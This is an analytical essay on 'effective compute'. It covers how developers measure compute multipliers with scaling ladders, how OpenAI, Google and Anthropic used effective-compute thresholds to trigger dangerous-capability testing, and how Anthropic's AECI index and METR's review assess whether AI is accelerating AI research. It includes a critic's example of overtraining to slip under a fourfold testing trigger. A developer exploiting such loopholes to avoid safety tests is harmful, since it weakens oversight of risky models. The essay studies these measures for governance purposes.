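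### A worked example

The basic tool is a scaling ladder, a series of small training runs whose compute budgets rise in equal ratios. To measure what one change to the recipe is worth, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Train a ladder with the current recipe, dividing each budget sensibly between parameters and text.
2. Train a second ladder at the same budgets with the change, retuning settings such as the learning rate so that the comparison is fair.
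3. Measure every model's loss on the same held-out text, and fit a curve of loss against compute to each ladder.
4. Choose a loss and read off how much compute each curve needs to reach it. The ratio is the compute multiplier.

The losses below are invented, but the curve resembles published ones. With the current recipe, the loss is 1.80 + 0.75 × (F/10^20)^−0.18, and no amount of compute can bring it below 1.80. The change shrinks the part of the loss above 1.80 by 7%.

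| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, current recipe | Loss, with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.518 | 3.397 |
| 10^19 | 2.935 | 2.855 |
| 10^20 | 2.550 | 2.497 |
| 10^21 | 2.296 | 2.261 |

At 10^20 FLOP, the part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.750 to 0.697. The multiplier is (0.750/0.697)^(1/0.18), or 1.5. The curve is so flat that the current recipe would need 50% more compute to match even this 0.053 drop.

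The same flatness magnifies measurement errors. At 10^21 FLOP, a true multiplier of 1.2 lowers the loss by only 0.016, so an error of 0.005 in the measured loss would change the estimated multiplier to 1.13 or 1.27. Developers can reduce this error by repeating runs and by fitting a curve through results at several sizes.

Suppose the developer finds two more changes, which multiply effective compute by 1.2 and 2. The product of all three multipliers is 3.6, so a final run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3.6 × 10^26 effective FLOP. If the previous flagship used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the old recipe, effective compute has risen 7.2-fold while physical compute has only doubled. The pair of ladders for one change takes only about 1/45,000 of the compute in the final run.

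### Multipliers in dollars

The fullest public account from a developer's side is Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which measures scale in dollars. In its example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A twofold multiplier would cut the cost of the 40% result to $5 million and the 60% result to $50 million. Developers usually spend the savings on training a better model rather than keeping them.

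Amodei counts multipliers in dollars, so he includes new hardware and better use of existing chips, which make training cheaper without changing the number of operations. Including these multipliers in a formula for effective FLOP would attribute hardware savings to the training recipe. The distinction matters for DeepSeek, whose innovations Amodei describes as mostly engineering efficiency.

Amodei's team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms shifted the curve by about 1.68-fold a year. In his essay, Amodei guesses that the rate for 2025 is about fourfold, apparently including gains from hardware and efficiency. At that rate, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the time of DeepSeek-V3. Amodei allowed another factor of 2 because DeepSeek-V3 was weaker than those models, so a training cost about eight times lower would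 not have been surprising.

DeepSeek reported a cost of about $6 million, and Amodei says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. The ratio is 5 if that means $30 million and about 8 if it means $50 million. Those numbers support the conclusion that DeepSeek was at best on trend, but the factor of 2 is Amodei's own allowance, and the essay gives no curve to support it. Amodei also calls such figures a "crude average" that leaves out differences between models, such as Claude's strength in coding.

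### From small runs to the large one

Amodei assumes that a twofold multiplier halves the cost of a training run at both $10 million and $100 million. The worked example also assumes a constant multiplier, but over a much wider range, since the largest run in its ladder uses 10^21 FLOP and the final run is 100,000 times larger.

The multiplier stays constant only if both curves have the same exponent. If the changed recipe had an exponent of 0.175 instead of 0.18, a multiplier of 1.5 at 10^20 FLOP would shrink to 1.02 at 10^26. With an exponent of 0.185, it would grow to 2.2. The lower exponent changes the loss by only 0.005 at the top of the ladder and by 0.036 at the bottom. A careful developer would notice the difference at the bottom, but it is useful evidence only if very small models follow the same power law as large ones.

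The developer can partly check the multipliers by forecasting the final run's loss from the ladder of smaller runs and comparing the forecast with the result. But nobody repeats the final run leaving out one change at a time, so if the loss is worse than forecast, the developer can't tell which multiplier was wrong.

Estimating effective compute from the final loss is also difficult because the result is sensitive to the floor, which the developer has to estimate from ladder runs that all finish far above it. In the example, the large run ends only 0.05 above the floor. Setting the floor 0.005 too low would make the combined multiplier of 3.6 look like 2.1, and setting it 0.005 too high would make it look like 6.5.

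### Multiplying the gains

Gains measured separately against the same old recipe may overlap. In the transformer experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was only 37% of what multiplying the separate gains had predicted. The same shortfall in the worked example would cut the rise over the previous flagship from 7.2-fold to 2.7-fold. A policy that requires safety tests after a fourfold rise would then no longer require them.

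A developer can mostly avoid this problem by testing each change on top of the changes it has already adopted. It can then multiply the gains together, provided they don't vary with scale. It can also run one more ladder with every change included. This is much better than multiplying separately measured gains, and a ladder takes far less compute than training a flagship model.

Errors due to chance are harder to remove. If the measured loss for a useless change is 0.005 too low by chance at 10^21 FLOP, the change appears to multiply effective compute by 1.06. Teams adopt the changes that look best, so they will adopt some of these too. Ten of them together would appear to multiply effective compute by 1.8 but would not improve the final model. Training a new ladder with all the changes included would expose most of the error.

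### Effective compute as a trigger for safety tests

From 2023 to 2025, three leading developers used effective compute in their rules for when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had the strictest written rules. Its 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and after any "major algorithmic breakthrough". Zvi Mowshowitz praised the doubling rule as tighter than Anthropic's, which allowed two doublings between tests.

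Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold rise in effective compute. It defines effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. By its rough estimate, a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits the usual practice of increasing parameters and training text together, since 2.5 times as much of both takes 6.25 times the compute.

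| Developer | Rise in effective compute | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of post-training improvements |

Anthropic defined a K-fold rise in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from K times the training compute. It planned to track this during pre-training with a weighted collection of datasets covering subjects such as coding and science. Once a model required stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause the training of any other model that reached the same effective compute. The officer overseeing the policy could also set a limit below fourfold if a model had only just passed its tests.

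Google and Anthropic also tried to build in a safety margin. Google meant to design its warning tests so that a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's first policy had a similar sixfold buffer. Anthropic had full access to its own training curves, but in October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict capabilities with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and it dropped the fixed buffer from its new policy.

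### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known test of the fourfold rule came on June 20, 2024, when Anthropic added a report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports that the new model solved 64% of problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the previous best. For each problem, the model must fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source project, and its code must pass tests that the model can't see. The addendum states that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not reach the fourfold threshold.

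Whether that is plausible depends on the test. Opus and the older Claude 3 Sonnet can serve as a crude two-model anchor family. The table shows each jump on the logistic scale and converts it to effective compute using the step from Claude 3 Sonnet to Opus. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much more compute Opus took, so the last two columns each use a different guess.

| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rise in effective compute if Opus took 5 times the compute | If Opus took 10 times |
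|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding test | 21% | 38% | 64% | 8 times | 19 times |
| GPQA (science) | 40.4% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 4 times | 8 times |
| MATH | 43.1% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 3 times | 5 times |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 1.6 times | 2 times |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost certainly crossed the threshold on the coding test but fell far short of it on MMLU. The public index, the ECI, also gives a low figure. Claude 3 Opus scores about the same as GPT-4 on it, 3 or 4 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to about a doubling. Anthropic's statement could therefore be correct for broad ability but misleading for coding, the skill that matters most to a model's ability to act on its own.

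One critic at the time argued that a threshold must be too high if a model can nearly double its score on such a realistic test without crossing it. The critic suggested that Anthropic commit in advance to revisiting the threshold whenever a result on a dangerous-capability test was at least 10% above its forecast. This is a good proposal because it directly tests whether effective compute predicts useful ability. It was unclear whether Anthropic had forecast the coding result at all.

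Anthropic described the gains in risky areas as consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can already do. Anthropic also ran safety tests that the policy did not require, on weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks and autonomous work. The model stayed below the company's warning levels, and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a near-final version. The threshold did little harm in this case only because Anthropic didn't rely on it. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, and its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports comprehensive testing under the policy.

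A second objection concerned overtraining. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens of text requires 120N² FLOP. A developer could next train a model a third the size on nine times the text, using 360N² FLOP, and get about the same performance. It could then train a model with 3N parameters on 60N tokens, using 1,080N² FLOP. Each step triples the compute, which stays under the fourfold limit, but the second step improves performance by as much as a ninefold increase in compute would. The critic suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was cheaper to use than Opus, was the overtrained model in such a sequence.

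Another commenter replied that the example counts physical compute. If effective compute is defined by equal performance, the first two models have nearly the same amount, and the final step triggers the test. The refitted loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues supports this reply. If N is 30 billion, the overtrained model has only about 1.2 times the first model's effective compute, and the last step increases it nearly eightfold. The critic answered that people often multiply physical compute by a standard multiplier, even for overtrained models, which leaves the loophole open. Anthropic's written definition is based on performance, which favours the reply, but Anthropic has not shown how it did the calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

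### Post-training doesn't fit on the same ladder

Loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of how much a model gains from post-training. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for these improvements and used calendar time instead. It first set the testing interval at three months, but found that this led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, so it changed the interval to six months.

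Calendar time is a poor proxy for progress when methods change quickly. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3, and the gain on the ECI was large enough to trigger a rule set at a fourfold increase in effective compute. Amodei thinks the extra training probably cost very little. A developer that tracked only pre-training loss would have recorded no change, and its six-month rule would not have triggered for more than five months.

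In principle, a developer can build a second ladder, plotting task success against compute for reinforcement learning. But the curve applies only to one base model and one set of tasks. A better base model would shift it, so the developer can't simply measure the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning separately and multiply them.

The gain also depends on how far the developer has already scaled the new stage. Amodei says that in early 2025, raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. That increase is 3% of the cost of a $30 million pre-training run. A multiplier measured then would be very large, but it would be little help in predicting the gain from a later increase from $100 million to $1 billion. Amodei also limits the biggest gains to mathematics, coding competitions and similar reasoning tasks.

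### The 35-fold year

Anthropic used the same accounting to describe the pace of the whole field. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024, the product of three factors:

- 4.2 for growth in training compute
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for post-training improvements

The first two figures are published estimates from Epoch AI. The third is Anthropic's own informal estimate, and it accounts for 31% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If the third figure were actually 1.5, effective compute would have grown 18-fold a year, and if it were 6, 71-fold.

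A factor of 3 every year for six years would mean that post-training had multiplied effective compute by about 730. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of 2020 to 2023, when developers mainly scaled pre-training and added a tiny bit of other training. A factor of 3 is probably too high for the start of the period, though it may be reasonable for the end.

Anthropic's two factors for better methods multiply to 8.4 a year, about twice Amodei's guess of fourfold. The two estimates could be compatible if Amodei's figure leaves out most post-training and includes chips that get about 1.4 times cheaper per operation each year. The remaining factor of 2.8, multiplied by 1.4, would then give roughly 4. Amodei's essay doesn't break the figure down, so this is only one possible explanation.

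Anthropic used the estimate to set a threshold. It would conclude that AI was dramatically accelerating AI development if the effective compute of the world's most capable model rose as much in one year as it had in two average years, or if Anthropic projected such a rise. Growth by a factor of 35 each year compounds to 1,225 over two years, which the policy rounds to about 1,000. Crossing the threshold would have required, at a minimum, security that could stop a state from stealing the model.

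Squaring the estimate also squares its error. With the lower and upper figures for post-training, the threshold would be about 310 or 5,000 instead of 1,000. A mistake in the 35 would therefore change the number but not the verbal definition, which is two years of progress in one. Anthropic has since restated the threshold in terms of a doubled rate of progress in capabilities.

The factors also suggest that the fourfold and sixfold triggers mattered less than it seemed. Because the policies tracked post-training by elapsed time, the relevant growth rate is 4.2 × 2.8, or about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would take nearly seven months to reach fourfold and almost nine to reach sixfold, so Anthropic's six-month rule and Google's three-month rule would normally have applied first.

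### What replaced the triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the doubling rule with a judgement about whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't address. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and smaller updates if their capabilities jump unexpectedly. OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and a trigger based on training compute can miss these.

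The new framework also measures acceleration in calendar time. One sign of its highest risk level for self-improvement is a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. This test doesn't require an exchange rate, but someone has to decide what counts as a generation. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that it doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

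OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) is an example of the newer approach. It reports that internal tests of the upcoming model Astra, along with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI based this warning on what the model could do and did not mention how much effective compute it represented.

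Google now runs a full assessment before the first external release of any new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases. For later versions, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a check after post-training for material changes in capability. The check uses the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. This covers improvements that don't show up in pre-training loss, but it gives Google more discretion than a fixed multiple did.

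Anthropic rewrote its policy around Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. Developers can also tell whether a new model has crossed a threshold by comparing its test results directly with those of an existing model. Anthropic (2026) concluded in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This method requires a stronger existing model, so it doesn't work for a model that is stronger than all the others, which is the case the effective-compute triggers were for.

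### What developers keep to themselves

Public documents explain the principle of the developers' method but leave out nearly everything needed to check a result. Anthropic's policy gives neither the full list of datasets nor their weights, and the addendum on Claude 3.5 Sonnet omits how far the model fell below the fourfold threshold. Google's definition is a single sentence. OpenAI's 2023 framework uses the term "effective compute" without giving a formula. Amodei gives typical sizes for multipliers but doesn't say which improvements produced them or exactly what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost.

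Developers have a commercial reason for secrecy. A twofold multiplier saves $50 million on a $100 million run, and a competitor who learned of it could save the same amount. But a developer could still let outsiders judge whether the method works by publishing its forecast of a model's benchmark scores before the final run and the actual scores afterward, without revealing any changes to its recipe.

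## Anthropic's internal index and what a doubled rate of progress means in compute

Under its safety policy, Anthropic now assesses whether AI capabilities are improving at twice their earlier rate. It tracks that rate on AECI, a private version of the ECI that also covers the company's unreleased models. If the exchange rate k is constant, a doubled rate on such an index means that effective compute gains twice as many e-folds a year. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve nearly three times as fast as before to supply the whole increase.

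### What goes into AECI

In April 2026 Anthropic reported AECI results in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the document it published about the model's abilities and safety tests. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, which combined them with Epoch's public data.

Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so a score of 160 on AECI may not represent the same capability as 160 on the public index. Anthropic revised the naming in the system card a day after publication to distinguish its internal version from the public leaderboard.

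The index uses hundreds of tests, but most were easier than Mythos Preview's level, which makes the model's score less certain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on the model's results, also raises the concern that Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for its own benchmarks. If the resulting advantage grew over time, it would look like faster progress.

### Slope ratios and where the line bends

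To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to AECI scores over time, joined at the release of a particular model. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means scores rise twice as fast after that release.

The Mythos Preview results depend heavily on which model marks the break.

| Breakpoint | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Slope ratio |
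|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The line in the second row covers only the two months between Opus 4.6's release on February 5, 2026, and Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the line's slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads scores of roughly 153 and 161 for the two models off Anthropic's graph. That 8-point rise is about six months of progress at the old rate, whereas a ratio of 4.3 implies more than eight. The lower ratio is the better guide because its later line covers more time, though Mythos Preview's score still strongly affects it.

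Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. In its system card, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

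Opus 4.7 didn't change the slope ratio, because Anthropic's calculation uses only models that advance the frontier, and Mythos Preview already had a higher score. This rule makes sense for tracking the best available model, but it also means that one exceptional model can keep the trend high for months while lower-scoring releases don't affect it.

Anthropic has continued to report on the AECI trajectory in its system cards, including those for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions two later estimates: a ratio of about 1.7 in a system card for a Haiku model, and a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the one for Opus 5.5.

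### The policy threshold

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

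Applying this rule requires a baseline rate but not k. Anthropic published two baselines within nine days of each other, 15.7 and 13.6 AECI points a year, which put a doubling at 31.4 and 27.2 points a year. A recent rate of 29 would be more than double the second baseline but less than double the first. An analyst therefore has to estimate the old and new rates from the same version of the index.

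The threshold's wording about the cause is also open to disagreement. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. That would miss the threshold if AI had to supply the entire doubling, but could meet it if AI only had to be the main one of several causes.

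Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

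The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small for any of these methods to detect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic then wrote in a securities filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, and waiting for a clear bend in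 the trend line could delay the finding by several months, because scores rising by 29 points a year instead of 15 gain only about 1.2 extra points a month.

### METR's assessment

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic provided data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, and benchmark scores for internal models. It also shared staffing figures and its own analyses of how much AI speeds up the work. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

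METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is an AECI slope ratio of 1.9, with a breakpoint in October 2025 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. This wider range better reflects how uncertain the ratio is given the public numbers, because the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis.

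When METR included models from every developer, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 is well short of the policy threshold.

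METR also says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Outsiders have to take this on trust because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

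### Doubling the total nearly triples the rate for methods

Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better methods. Let c be the yearly growth in physical training compute and m the yearly growth in the algorithmic residual, both in e-folds. The total is c + m. If the total doubles while c stays the same, the new residual growth m′ must satisfy

c + m′ = 2(c + m)

so m′ = c + 2m. Dividing by m gives the factor by which methods have to speed up:

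m′/m = 2 + c/m

Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year (between Anthropic's older figure of 4.2 and Epoch's 5) and the residual grows sixfold. Then c = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50 and m = ln 6 ≈ 1.79, so methods have to improve 2.8 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

Ordinary growth factors give the same answer. Effective compute was growing 27-fold a year (4.5 × 6). At twice the rate, it grows by two years' worth in one year, or 729-fold (27 × 27). Training compute still grows only 4.5-fold, so the residual has to contribute a factor of 162 (729 ÷ 4.5). That is two years of progress in methods at the old rate (6 × 6), multiplied by another 4.5 to replace the missing second year of compute growth.

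For any slope ratio s, the same calculation gives m′/m = s + (s − 1)c/m. The table applies this formula to METR's results.

| Speed-up in total progress | Where the figure comes from | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth in the residual | Speed-up in methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No acceleration | 27 times | 6 times | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 38 times | 8 times | 1.2 |
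| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 100 times | 22 times | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | METR's main AECI estimate | 520 times | 120 times | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | Policy threshold | 730 times | 160 times | 2.8 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 14,000 times | 3,100 times | 4.5 |

The last column is much more reliable than the two before it because it changes little with the residual's assumed growth rate. If the residual had been growing threefold a year, doubling the total rate of progress would require methods to improve 3.4 times as fast. If it had been growing tenfold, they would have to improve 2.7 times as fast. The factors Anthropic once used for the whole field, 4.2 for compute and 8.4 for methods, also give 2.7. The yearly growth factors are exponentials of an uncertain baseline multiplied by an uncertain ratio, so errors in either affect them more.

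Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 for the same quantity, which she calls the growth of compute multipliers. By the formula above, c/m would then be between 0.5 and 1. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, the old residual would have to be between 4.5-fold and 20-fold, which covers most central estimates for frontier progress. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

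A residual of 160-fold a year is hard to believe as a gain in algorithms alone. If it applied at every scale, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP training run one year later using only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The residual also includes better data, distillation, longer thinking and training aimed at the tested tasks. Some of these can raise a score on well-specified problems very quickly without making the rest of a model's training 160 times as efficient.

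### Why Epoch's exchange rate doesn't apply to AECI

Converting AECI points to compute at the ECI's rate would be careless, even though the two indexes have risen at similar rates. AECI rose about 14 to 16 points a year before the break, and reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on the ECI. A tenfold increase in training compute corresponds to about 11 points on the ECI, so applying that rate to a recent AECI trend of 29 points a year would give 430-fold annual growth in effective compute.

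That calculation applies a conversion rate from one scale to a gain measured on another. If a tenfold increase in compute were worth 14 AECI points, the same trend would mean 120-fold growth, and if it were worth 8, 4,200-fold growth. Nothing Anthropic has published establishes which rate is closer to correct.

Even if AECI and the ECI pinned the same two models at 130 and 150, their exchange rates wouldn't be equal. Epoch's older index and the ECI give different values of k for the same Meta models, probably in part because their benchmarks differ. AECI differs from the ECI far more, since hundreds of internal tests determine the distances between its models' scores.

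*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes Ramez Naam's attempt to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale using a Claude model. The result looked less impressive than Anthropic's. According to the article, the method may have gone wrong, because the converted score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match its public score. With so few shared results, an error in one or two can shift the whole conversion.

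Anthropic could solve this by publishing AECI scores for an anchor family of models with known training compute. Meta's older models would give a rough value of k if they can score above zero on enough of the internal tests. Anthropic's own models would be better, since it knows exactly how much compute each one took.

A slope ratio avoids the problem because k cancels out, but only if k is the same before and after the break. Suppose newer models gain 20% more AECI points from each e-fold of compute, perhaps because developers now use more of it to train on the kinds of tasks in the index. A slope ratio of 1.9 would then mean only about 1.6 times as many e-folds a year, and the speed-up in methods would be about 2.1 rather than 2.7.

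### Reinforcement learning that arrived late

Under a rival explanation, Anthropic's trend did bend, but AI research assistance was not the cause. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry-wide acceleration in 2024 was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed a change of about the same size only in late 2025, and it is visible on the public ECI alone.

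On this reading, each company sped up once, roughly twofold, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI did so first and led the frontier for a while. Anthropic, whose trend was slightly steeper before and after its speed-up, then caught up. Nostalgebraist observes that the frontier's speed hasn't doubled twice, to four times its original rate. Few people credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so it is odd to treat them as the main cause of a similar one at Anthropic.

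This would also help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. OpenAI's faster progress after 2024 makes the earlier part of the combined trend steeper, so the slope increases less in October 2025. If a company with a slightly steeper trend then took the lead, we would expect a ratio modestly above 1.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation. A developer can start reinforcement learning at a small scale, or move compute to it from pre-training, without its total compute growing any faster. According to Amodei, spending on reinforcement learning was still small in early 2025 and the gains were huge, which suggests that this can happen.

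Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's breakpoint. Nostalgebraist's account therefore holds only if Anthropic scaled up this kind of training well after first using it. METR's view is partly compatible with that account, since it thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But METR believes AI became the main reason that progress stayed fast in 2026, and its reasons for believing this are redacted.

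If the cause was a one-time change in training, Anthropic's scores would follow a steeper but straight line until the new training stage used up its share of the budget. If better AI is instead speeding up the research that improves AI, the line should keep getting steeper. One year of scores after the break is too little to distinguish a straight line from a gradually steepening curve.

### A one-off jump from a larger model

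Mythos Preview may simply have been a much bigger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier above Opus, and a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Anthropic trained the model with around 10^27 FLOP. That is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend, but it could be well above the trend for Anthropic's own models.

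One step up in model size could supply enough effective compute to explain the jump, without any faster progress in methods. If a normal year's gain of 13.6 AECI points reflects 27-fold growth in effective compute, the model's 5.8 points above the trend correspond to a factor of about 4. Public estimates allow for 15-fold to 54-fold growth, which gives a factor between about 3 and 5.5. Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend line nine days later, as we would expect if it were a smaller model.

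Anthropic gave a different account at the time. After interviewing the people responsible for the gains it could identify, it attributed those gains to human research and said that AI had not helped significantly. It conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. A research advance and a larger training run could both have contributed.

A one-time jump with no lasting change in slope raises the slope ratio at first, but the effect fades over time. Suppose scores rise 15 points a year, with one extra jump of 6 points soon after the breakpoint. After a year the total gain is 21 points, so the slope ratio is about 1.4. After two years the gain is 36 points, or 18 a year, and the ratio is down to 1.2. A lasting change in slope would keep the ratio steady.

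METR's data do not show that decline. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

A combination of the two is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with help from Claude and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points well. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, gives 1.69. By the arithmetic above, methods would then be improving about 2.2 times as fast as before, even though total progress would fall short of the policy threshold.

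When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the rest improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for Mythos models. Both trends can't continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger Mythos models. Anthropic may be distilling Mythos into its smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly and then slow down. Dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation and suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. The error bars are wide enough that this apparent increase from 1.5 times to double could also be noise.

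METR's statement that training compute did not begin to scale up faster bears directly on the jump, but its published wording is ambiguous. Dprkay wonders whether it covers only the change in slope, or also means that Mythos Preview was on trend and the later Opus models were below trend. If training compute rose an extra fourfold during the year, methods would have to improve only 2.1 times as fast, instead of 2.8 times, to double the total rate of progress.

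### More researchers, or more compute for experiments

Better methods come from people's work and from experiments, and a developer can increase either one. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labor × experiment compute)

Making methods improve 2.8 times as fast then takes about 8 times the effective labor if experiment compute follows its previous trend. Cotra rounds the speedup to a range of 2 to 3, which takes 4 to 9 times the labor. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12-fold, close to her estimate.

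In April, 130 employees answered an opt-in poll about Mythos Preview and reported an average uplift of about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, and thought that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or around 40-fold. On the assumptions used here, that implies that the pace of discovery rises with labor to the power of 0.28, rather than 0.5, the square root Cotra uses.

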